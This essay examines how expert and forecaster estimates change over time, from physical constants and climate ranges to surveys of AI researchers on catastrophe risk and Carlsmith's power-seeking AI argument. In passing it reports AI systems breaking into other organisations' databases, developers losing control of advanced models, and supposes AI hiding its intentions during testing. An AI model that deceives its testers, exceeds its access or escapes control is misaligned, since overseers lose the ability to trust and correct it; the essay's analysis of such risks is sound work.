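Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, found that physicists had regularly understated their errors, even though the quantities they measure don't change and better instruments eventually reveal how wrong they were.

The speed of light is a good example. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value of 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. In 1941, after several new measurements had agreed on a lower figure, he recommended 299,776, again give or take 4. The true value is 299,792.458, so his first estimate was within its stated margin. The new measurements were all too low, and his revised estimate was off by about four times its margin.

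Alexander Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, proposed a formula for how far such errors run beyond what scientists expect. He assumed that errors follow a bell curve whose true width is larger than the stated width by an unknown factor. A single number, u, describes how large that factor tends to be, and u = 0 means that the stated width is right. When u is at least 1, the chance that an error exceeds x stated standard deviations, for x of 3 or more, is approximately

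exp(−x / (0.7u + 0.6)).

A value of u around 1 roughly fits a range of physical measurements, and a value around 3 roughly fits past forecasts of American energy use.

| | Stated width correct | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error above 3 standard deviations | 0.3% | 10% | 33% |
| Chance of an error above 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 2% | 16% |
| Factor by which to widen a 95% range | 1 | 2 | 4 |

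Each value in the table's last row is the x at which the formula gives 5%, divided by 1.96, the usual number of standard deviations for a 95% range. For u = 1, x is 1.3 × ln 20, or about 3.9, and dividing by 1.96 gives about 2.

The energy forecasters were further off than the physicists, even though they too could see how earlier forecasts had turned out. The formula applies to ranges for quantities, such as the year when AI matches human abilities, but not directly to a single probability, such as a 10% chance of catastrophe. Its accuracy also depends on u, which is chosen by comparing many past forecasts with outcomes, and there are no past AI catastrophes to use for that comparison.

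### Asking again years later

Few researchers have put the same question to experts twice, several years apart. The best-known case outside AI concerns how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall polled specialists in 2010 and 2012 and reported the results in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets* (2013). The middle estimate was 29 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 84 cm. Bamber led a new elicitation in 2018, with separate estimates for two levels of warming.

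| Elicitation | Middle estimate for 2100 | Level with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 29 cm | 84 cm |
| 2018, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 2018, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 178 cm |

Comparing the 2012 estimates with the 2018 estimates for the lower warming level suggests that opinion had barely changed, while comparing them with those for the higher level suggests that the danger had doubled. Neither comparison shows simply how experts revised their views, because both the questions and the people differed. Cooke's records list 10 scored experts in 2012 and 20 in 2018, so at least half of the later group had not been in the earlier one.

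Bamber and his colleagues concluded in 2018 that experts had become less certain over those years, mainly because of doubts about how ice sheets flow and break up. A coherent forecaster can become less certain after learning something, although she cannot expect in advance that she will. In this case, research had revealed ways ice could collapse that earlier estimates had largely left out.

The weights were a further source of instability. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi recalculated them for the 2018 panel using every set of 13 of its 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. A panel's combined answer could therefore change even if no expert changed their mind. The experts will also get no feedback on their forecasts for 2100 for many decades, although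 satellites measure ice loss every year.

Forecasts about wind energy can be checked sooner. In 2015, Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked 163 experts how far the cost of wind power would fall. Their median forecast was a fall of 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. Costs then fell much faster than the experts had predicted. In 2020, Wiser's team surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs to fall a further 37–49% by 2050. That would make wind power about half as expensive in 2050 as the 2015 group had forecast.

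The experts expected nearly the same percentage fall in cost in both surveys. Their forecast of the actual cost halved mainly because the later survey started from a lower cost. Nearly all of the 2015 group had also erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts could not remove the error.

Volcanologists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat repeated their estimates far more often. The Soufrière Hills volcano began erupting in 1995, and a scientific committee used the classical model to reassess the danger about every six months, and later about once a year. Many of its questions concerned the coming year, so the experts soon learned what had happened. Colson and Cooke say the programme produced a lot of data on expert performance, but they left it out of their comparison because the same people sat on so many of its panels. That overlap makes the data unusually useful for studying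 how experts revise their estimates. But the volcano was changing too, so a new estimate could reflect either a new lava dome or a change of mind.

### A climate range that barely moved

In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5–4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range in 1990, 1995 and 2001. It raised the lower end to 2°C in 2007 and lowered it back to 1.5°C in 2013.

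Over those 34 years, climate models improved greatly and scientists gathered far more data on past and present climates. The range's stability through all this doesn't show that it was right, because nobody knew the true value in 2013 and so the range had never been checked against it. The range was also wide, with an upper end three times the lower one, so new evidence could shift opinion a long way within it without moving either end.

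The range also did not always mean the same thing. The 1979 panel attached no probability to it, whereas the IPCC in 2013 gave the true value at least a 66% chance of falling inside. The panels were not independent, because each knew what earlier panels had said and would have had to justify a change more carefully than a repetition. Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the range had become an anchor that helped scientists and policymakers work together, and that this role partly explained its stability.

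In 2021 the IPCC combined several lines of evidence to narrow the range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C. The new range lies entirely within the old one, so the 1979 panel may well have been right. The 34 years of agreement were weak evidence for that, because the range would probably have stayed the same even if the true value had been close to one of its ends. Similarly, if a survey of AI researchers produces the same median every year, that stability is weak evidence that the median is right, and no improved measurement is coming that could test it.

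### Forecasters who learn the outcome

Forecasting tournaments offer the most detailed record of how people revise probabilities, but they cover only questions whose answers forecasters later learned. Between 2011 and 2014, thousands of volunteers forecast events in world politics in a tournament backed by American intelligence, and they could change their estimates as often as they liked until the answer was known. The organisers later named the top 2% superforecasters.

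Augenblick and Rabin's finding of 20% too much movement comes from 593,218 estimates that 3,408 of these forecasters made on 291 events. Movement is measured in squared changes, so the typical change was only about 10% too large. Most of the forecasters (64%) moved their estimates too much, and this tendency was partly a personal trait. Among forecasters who made more than the average number of estimates, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

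Random errors in reporting could in principle explain the excess. Augenblick and Rabin calculated that the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points when the true belief was 50%, and thought this implausibly large. Incentives are also relevant, since the organisers paid the forecasters for taking part rather than for being right.

Markets overreacted less. Odds on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much during sports matches, and only 1.2% too much once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Combining many people's opinions may cancel out some of the individual overreaction, but bettors also stand to lose money, and the volunteers did not.

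One likely cause of excess movement is that people misjudge how strong new evidence is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Someone who follows AI news closely sees weak evidence nearly every day. If she behaves like these subjects, her estimate will move too much in ordinary weeks and too little when something important happens.

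The tournaments' most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. This is compatible with the finding that forecasts moved too much, because small steps add very little movement. Frequent updaters looked up more information, were more open-minded and improved over time. Forecasters trained in probability made smaller revisions, which accounted for part of their improvement in accuracy.

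Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate mainly because their initial estimates were better than other people's and needed less correction, so adopting the habit would not necessarily make someone accurate. Small revisions are a useful sign of skill on political questions because researchers could compare the estimates with what happened. They cannot do this for AI catastrophe, so a person who starts with a bad estimate and adjusts it by a point at a time will look just like one who started with a good estimate.

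## What surveys and panels of AI risk show

Researchers have asked thousands of AI specialists how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but they have rarely asked the same people twice. In the longest series of surveys, the median answer was 5% three times in seven years. The distribution of answers changed more than the median suggests, and changes in how researchers asked the question affected the answers at least as much as the passing of time.

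### The same median three times

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions, according to the *FAQ* about its methods. It had not released the 2024 results when it wrote the FAQ. For the 2023 survey, the group contacted about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 15% took part. The 2022 survey covered only two of those venues. To avoid attracting mainly worried researchers, the group described the topic in its invitations as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk.

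One of the questions was first asked in 2016. Respondents assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The table shows the probability they gave the worst outcome, using figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022).

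| Survey | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | | | |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% | 559 |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% | 2,704 |

The share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell by ten percentage points in fourteen months. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than five points. The newly added venues don't explain it either, since researchers there held similar opinions to the rest. The people who answered in 2023 really were less worried than those who answered in 2022, and the median gave no sign of it. They had not simply become optimists, because the mean probability of an extremely good outcome fell slightly too. (Over the same period, the forecast date for machines of this kind moved 13 years closer.)

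The median stayed at 5% because people answer in round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. Probably nearly all of the 20% in between answered exactly 5%. The median would therefore have changed only if another eight people in a hundred had dropped below 5%, or another twelve had gone up to 10%. But in 2022, the median would have been 10% if only three more people in a hundred had answered 10% instead of 5%, and the next survey would have seemed to show that the risk had halved.

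The median estimate was otherwise steady between 2016 and 2022, but in 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked 524 machine learning researchers a similar question and got a median of 2%. Across all four surveys, the median therefore falls by more than half and then recovers. A small difference in wording or respondents could account for the dip, because the 2019 question was not identical to the others and the answers are so coarse.

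### A considered view or a round number

Grace later thought that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, so in 2022 she added the questions about extinction or disempowerment. In 2023 each respondent got one of three versions at random.

| Version of the question in 2023 | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause it | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |

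The median for the version about losing control is twice that for the general version, but the shares in the last column differ by only four points. With samples of this size, chance would produce a gap that big about one time in ten. The 100-year limit lowered the share by six points but left the median unchanged. Grace had suspected as much in 2022, when the general and loss-of-control versions also had medians of 5% and 10%, and pointed out that the middle answer lies close to the divide between those two numbers. Since the pattern appeared twice, the wording may well have some effect, but the doubled median greatly exaggerates it.

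A more basic doubt is whether people who say 5% mean it. Someone who thinks in whole percentages might write 5% for a chance that she would, on reflection, put at one in a million. AI Impacts replies that such a person would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave answers like 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as attempts at a tiny number. Many respondents were also willing to enter zero. In 2022, a quarter of them entered 0% for an extremely bad outcome.

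That answers the concern that people who say 5% mean one in a million. But they may still say 5% simply because they think something is unlikely and don't want to rule it out. Respondents also reported how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", which meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

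As AI Impacts argues, this result shows that committed campaigners are not inflating the median. It also shows that researchers give an answer of 5% without studying the question. An answer given with so little thought could stay the same for years even if the evidence changed. However, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates, so more thought does not seem to lead them to consider the risk negligible.

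The constant median is therefore poor evidence of stable belief. It could have stayed the same even if concern fell between 2022 and 2023, or if many respondents chose a number on the spot. Asking some of them again a few weeks later would help distinguish these possibilities, because improvised answers are more likely to change.

### What argument changes

Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to think and argue. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the forecasters' median estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

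| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risk | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and the debate hardly changed either group's views. Another essay or debate is therefore unlikely to change them, and large revisions among such people will probably require real-world events. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are good, because the two groups were about equally hard to persuade and can't both be right about how much risk the evidence supports.

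The group medians are also less precise than they look. The interval for the AI experts covers a factor of twenty, so a second tournament with newly recruited AI experts could produce 1% or 8% even if nobody in the field had changed their mind. Summaries also cause confusion. Saeri and colleagues describe the tournament's forecasters as giving roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI, but that was the AI experts' figure. A reader who later saw the superforecasters' 0.38% might think that forecasters had become much less worried.

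The Harvard audience polled by Kestin and Soares changed their views far more readily, and how much they changed them depended on how well they already knew the arguments.

| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised | Lowered | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

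Newcomers and the well-read gave similar estimates before the event and differed only afterwards. This would happen if the well-read had already taken the arguments into account, as a coherent forecaster would, but also if they had merely become attached to their opinions. The expert row is based on two people who changed their answers, so it is weak evidence that expertise makes people resistant to this kind of talk.

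The Harvard poll also shows how coarse answer ranges can exaggerate a change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, an apparent jump of 20 points, while the mean rose by about six points. The share who called themselves very or completely confident also rose, from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs rather than becoming confused, but it could also reflect how persuasive the event was. They polled people only before and after the event, so nobody knows how many of the new estimates lasted.

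The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues could in principle show how experts revise their estimates when they see each other's reasons. The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. However, the published results give only one set of catastrophe probabilities, with no comparison between rounds. The team has put its data online, so other researchers may be able to work out how much the experts changed their estimates.

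To save time, the team pre-filled the questionnaire with each expert's earlier answers. Changing an answer took more effort than keeping it, so the data would tend to make opinions look more stable than they were. Asking experts to answer afresh can make opinions look less stable than they are, since experts may misremember their earlier answers and give different ones without having changed their minds.

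The study is also a useful baseline for a future one, within limits. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 of them rated each risk. For dangerous AI capabilities, the mean was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. If the study were repeated with a new panel of the same size, the new mean would have to differ by about seven points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, though a matched panel could detect a smaller change.

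### The same people nine months later

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel comes closest to tracking how the same experts' estimates of catastrophic risk change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys this group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. In summer 2025 it asked them how much AI will have affected society by 2040, and it repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

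The panel used a ten-level scale devised by the American statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided their probability among the levels, which gives an expected level for each person.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
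| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These averages make opinion look steadier than it was. Over nine months, 74% of the 264 ended within one level of where they started, 15% rose by more than one level, and 11% fell by more than one. So about a quarter changed their forecast by more than the distance between credit cards and electricity, but most of those changes cancelled out in the averages.

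The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' averages also shrank, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, almost entirely because the superforecasters moved up faster. In summer 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level. By spring, they most often chose "technology of the century", which the experts already favoured. The tournament's months of debate had produced no such convergence on risk. Nine months of watching AI develop may have done more to bring the two groups together than debate could, although the questions were too different for a firm comparison.

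None of this measures catastrophic risk, because a technology as important as agriculture could be wonderful or terrible. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. A panellist who moved from level 8 to level 9 might have been thinking of new medicines or of machines taking control. The institute's forecasts of AI-caused mass death, from May and June 2026, address catastrophe directly. If it asks the same people those questions again, their answers will show how individual experts revise estimates of AI catastrophe over months instead of hours.

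### Surveys that have no second round

People who work on existential risk give much higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, before a private meeting, the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

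The question did not mention AI. Most attendees surely had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Attendees also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Any of them could give a very different number next year just by interpreting the question differently.

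The organisers held an earlier summit in 2023 but published no earlier figures alongside these, so the survey doesn't show whether estimates have changed. A future edition would be hard to compare with this one because the median would depend heavily on whom the organisers invited. People who aren't convinced of the danger are also unlikely to build a career around it. One critic objected that the organisers selected attendees partly for a shared outlook and gave them influential memos to read. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

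Other recent surveys asked about attitudes, and journalists can easily mistake the results for changes in risk estimates. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The first result concerns policy for the most advanced systems and the second concerns the preferred speed of all AI progress, so comparing them doesn't show that support for slowing down has grown. Neither result measures how likely respondents think a catastrophe is.

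A University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and the results seem to point the other way. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that existential threats are not the main worry for most of them. AI Impacts puts that survey's response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own, so the UCL answers may be less representative.

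The London result, even if accurate, is compatible with a median of 5%. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something she considers nearly certain. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Saeri and colleagues found a similar difference within one study. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth among 24 risks when all the experts picked their three greatest concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated each risk's severity.

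Mariami Tkeshelashvili, lead author of a survey of American national security leaders by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), said that many respondents had had to update their predictions in the last few months. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* also quotes her as saying she was sure that later incidents, in which developers lost control of advanced models, would have influenced the results. Her account suggests that at least one group of specialists recently revised their predictions, but it does not show by how much or whether the predictions concerned catastrophe.

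### Wording compared with time

The 2023 AI Impacts survey provides an unusually clean test of wording because it asked some respondents about nearly the same outcome in two ways. When respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, the mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. A random group of about half of them also answered the undated question about extinction or severe disempowerment, and their mean was 16.2%.

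If anything, the first figure, for extremely bad outcomes, should be the higher one. It assumes that machines will surpass humans at every task, whereas the question about extinction allows that they may never do so. Extremely bad outcomes should also include extinction and probably most kinds of permanent disempowerment. Respondents may have given lower answers to the first question because they had to leave room for four other outcomes, or higher answers to the second because the mention of disempowerment made them think of more dangers. The seven-point difference within one survey is larger than the five-point fall in the mean between 2022 and 2023.

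The answer format can affect estimates far more than the wording of the question. When researchers asked college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they asked for it as "1 in X", after giving examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, one-fiftieth of the lightning probability.

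| What differed | Answers | Larger ÷ smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Year: 2022 or 2023, same question to AI researchers (mean) | 14%, 9% | 1.6 |
| An hour of argument at Harvard (mean) | 50.5%, 56.9% | 1.1 |
| One of five outcomes, or a direct question about extinction (mean) | 9%, 16.2% | 1.8 |
| Any cause involving AI, or only loss of control (median) | 5%, 10% | 2 |
| Percentage, or "1 in X" with examples (median) | 5%, 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

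AI Impacts doubts that the last effect applies to its own respondents, partly because it knows of only one case in which researchers have seen such an extreme effect. It also argues that if comparison with other rare events made the risk of AI catastrophe look minute, people who think hard about the subject should lower their estimates, and they don't. This is reasonable, but people who find the risk minute may also stop thinking about it, which would leave mostly worried people among those who have thought a lot. A better test would be to assign AI researchers at random to one of the two formats. Until someone does that, the 5% median relies on an answer format that made an enormous difference to another educated group's estimates.

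Definitions of harm also affect the estimates. In pilot tests, Saeri and colleagues set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks on their list already cost more than $10 billion a year. They warn that small changes to such thresholds could move individual risks above or below 10%. The estimates also depended on the assumed response to the danger, with the mean for dangerous capabilities falling from 21.5% to 12% under practical countermeasures. If a headline left out that assumption, readers could mistake the difference for a collapse in concern.

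Sometimes the organisers misread the answers. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of how AI had developed. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panellist who was 51% sure of undeniably rapid progress might answer 51%, or might answer 100% because she expected everyone to choose "rapid progress". After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to match the question.

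These effects probably distort the trend in estimates less than their level. AI Impacts kept its wording almost unchanged between 2022 and 2023, so the wording probably affected answers in much the same way in both years. The fall in the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more is therefore better established than the claim that AI researchers put the risk at 5%. Unfortunately, the level matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

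## Why AI risk estimates change

An estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe usually combines judgements about whether anyone will build sufficiently advanced AI by a given date, whether it will pursue goals its makers did not intend, whether safeguards will fail, and whether the result will be catastrophic. A forecaster who multiplies these probabilities together can double her estimate by raising each one a little. Judgements about dates have changed the most since 2022, but they affect some risk estimates far more than others.

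### Small changes multiply

Carlsmith's 5% is the product of the probabilities he gave to six claims in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first released in April 2021. He estimated each one assuming that the claims above it were true, so the probabilities can be multiplied. The last column shows a hypothetical revision.

| Claim | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Imaginary revision |
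|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build advanced AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 48% |
| Dangerous systems go into use and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 77% |
| The failures grow until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 48% |
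| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 10.4% |

The overall estimate doubles even though no single probability rises by more than 15 points. To double it by changing only one claim, a forecaster would have to raise the probability of the third or fifth claim from 40% to 80%, because doubling any of the others would put it above 100%.

By March 2022 Carlsmith's estimate was above 10%. He told a Harvard audience that he had become more worried about the second to fifth claims in particular, according to *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. He had not settled on new figures for them and did not say what had changed his mind. In May 2022 he added a note to the report with the higher total, again without giving reasons.

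Forecasters often revise their probabilities for several claims for the same reason, which makes large changes in the overall estimate more likely. Suppose a forecaster multiplies four probabilities together to get the overall estimate, then revises each one up or down by a factor of 1.19. If the revisions are independent, all four go up only one time in 16, and the overall estimate typically changes by a factor of about 1.4. If one discovery moves all four in the same direction, the overall estimate doubles or halves. Proof that AI systems can hide their intentions during testing might do this, since it would make safe systems seem harder to build, dangerous ones more likely to be used, and their failures harder to contain.

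Carlsmith's estimate could rise to 40% or more depending on his mood. His considered revision, from 5% to above 10%, was smaller than his ordinary swings.

### Changing the method

One of Carlsmith's worries was that an estimate can depend on how many steps the argument is divided into. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80% on any claim, and so gives each step 80%, will get 51% from an argument with three steps, 26% from one with six and 7% from one with twelve. The number of steps is largely arbitrary, so she could lower her estimate by describing the same danger in more detail.

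Eli Lifland, a forecaster, raises a related objection in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Carlsmith asks what would have to go wrong to cause a catastrophe. Lifland would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because he thinks Carlsmith's framing may bias people towards low estimates. If safety requires four things to go right, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 59%. But this framing can also bias people, because a longer list of requirements makes disaster look more likely. A forecaster who switches framings could change her estimate severalfold without learning anything new about AI.

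One writer who documented such a change in detail put the chance of doom at 3.38% in 2025 and 17.42% a year later. Both estimates started from the same list of eleven reasons why doom might not happen. In 2025 the list gave a 37.5% chance of doom. The writer thought this was far too high and discounted it because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, superforecasters gave low estimates, and people inside AI companies and governments seemed unworried.

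In 2026 the list gave 42.22%. The writer now rejected the first and third discounts and instead took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on the superforecasters' median of 0.88% for a catastrophe by 2050:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Applying the old discount to the new odds would have given about 4.1%, so new evidence accounts for less than one point of the 14-point rise, and the change of method accounts for the rest. If the method is changed first, the evidence accounts for about two points. The writer acknowledges that most of the increase came from the method and that the 60% weight was largely arbitrary. The type of average also matters, since averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 4.9%.

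During that year, AI systems broke into other organisations' databases, which made the writer less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness. But such incidents also alarmed companies and officials, which made the writer more hopeful that people would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time.

### Dates that move

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers estimate the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the estimate moved only from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months, which included the launch of ChatGPT, it moved to 2047. The estimate for a similar milestone, when machines could take over every occupation, went from 2136 in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and then to 2116 in 2023.

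Question wording affects these dates even more than time does. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that half of the respondents in 2023 gave years for fixed probabilities, and the rest gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The shift since 2022 still looks real, because both figures are below the 37 years found in the earlier survey with both versions combined.

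Well-known individual forecasters have moved their predicted dates back and forth. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who published several dates for AI that can do nearly all intellectual work moved them earlier. In 2025, most moved them later, and those who revised between January and April 2026 all moved them earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, followed the same pattern in 2025 and 2026. Many of these forecasters define such AI differently, and some have changed their definitions between forecasts, so the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

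A simple model that the AI Futures Project published in 2026 shows how sensitive these dates are to their inputs. In Kokotajlo's version, AI currently doubles programmers' speed, which is an extra speed of 1, and this extra speed doubles every five months. The group expects AI to be able to replace an AI company's programmers when the total speed-up reaches 20 times. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If it doubles every three and a half months instead, this takes 15 months. If AI currently makes programmers only 4% faster, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower limit, it takes 44 months. A new survey of programmers could therefore move the date by a year or more.

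The group has also clarified that it now bases its dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, although some members had been assuming there would be none. This change could explain part of any difference between the old and new dates.

### What an earlier date does to the risk

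When a forecaster starts to expect advanced AI sooner, how much her risk estimate rises depends on the deadline in the question. Suppose that in 2023 she gives a 20% chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe soon after it arrives, whenever that is. She first gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, then moves that date to 2047. The table assumes a constant yearly chance of arrival, which fits the survey fairly well. A 50% chance by 2047 would then imply an 11% chance by 2027, and the researchers surveyed gave 10%.

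| Catastrophe by | 50% chance of arrival by 2060 | 50% chance of arrival by 2047 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 5.5% | 7.8% | 1.4 |
| 2070 | 11.7% | 14.9% | 1.3 |
| 2100 | 15.3% | 17.8% | 1.2 |
| No deadline | 20% | 20% | 1 |

The 13-year shift raises her estimate for 2030 by half. It doesn't affect an estimate without a deadline, because she expects advanced AI to arrive eventually either way. A change in expected timing also could not have doubled Carlsmith's estimate. If he had become certain that advanced AI would be feasible by 2070, his estimate would have risen only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

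An earlier expected arrival date could still raise the undated risk by leaving less time to make AI safe. If losing 13 years of preparation raises the chance of catastrophe on arrival from 20% to 25%, the forecaster's undated estimate rises by a quarter, and her estimate for 2030 goes from 2.5% to 4.6%. But when the surveyed researchers' expected date moved 13 years closer, their mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell, so either they did not reason this way as a group or something else outweighed this effect.

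### Forecasts that came due

Epoch AI, a research group, checked 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. They were more worried than most AI researchers, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
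|---|---|---|
| Score on open-ended AI research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software faults fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contest tasks solved | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

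The forecasters predicted the results of most tests of AI ability well, but were less accurate about AI's effects in the real world. OpenAI raised its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and the forecasters had given this only a 30% chance.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on these questions as people who expected it later, so a year of results gave neither group much reason to adopt the other's view. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt the tests measure what matters.

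In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament had given this a 2.3% chance. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published an assessment of the accuracy of the tournament's short-term forecasts.

A surprise like this should change a forecaster's risk estimate if she thinks faster progress is more dangerous. Suppose she is 90% confident that progress will be slow. She gives an AI a 1% chance of winning gold if progress is slow and a 14% chance if it is fast, so her overall forecast is 2.3%. Once an AI wins gold, her confidence in fast progress should rise from 10% to 61%. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% with slow progress and 10% with fast progress, her overall risk estimate should rise from 2.8% to 6.9%.

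It is unclear whether the superforecasters raised their estimates of AI risk. In 2022 their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. In 2026 the median superforecaster on the institute's panel gave a 2.4% chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by the same date. The second event is much broader, so the estimate for it should be higher even if nobody has become more worried.

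### The same person, two numbers

Public figures' estimates often seem to change a lot, but few of the pairs of estimates in the table below are about the same event over the same period.

| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021: 5% by 2070 | 2022: over 10% by 2070 | Yes |
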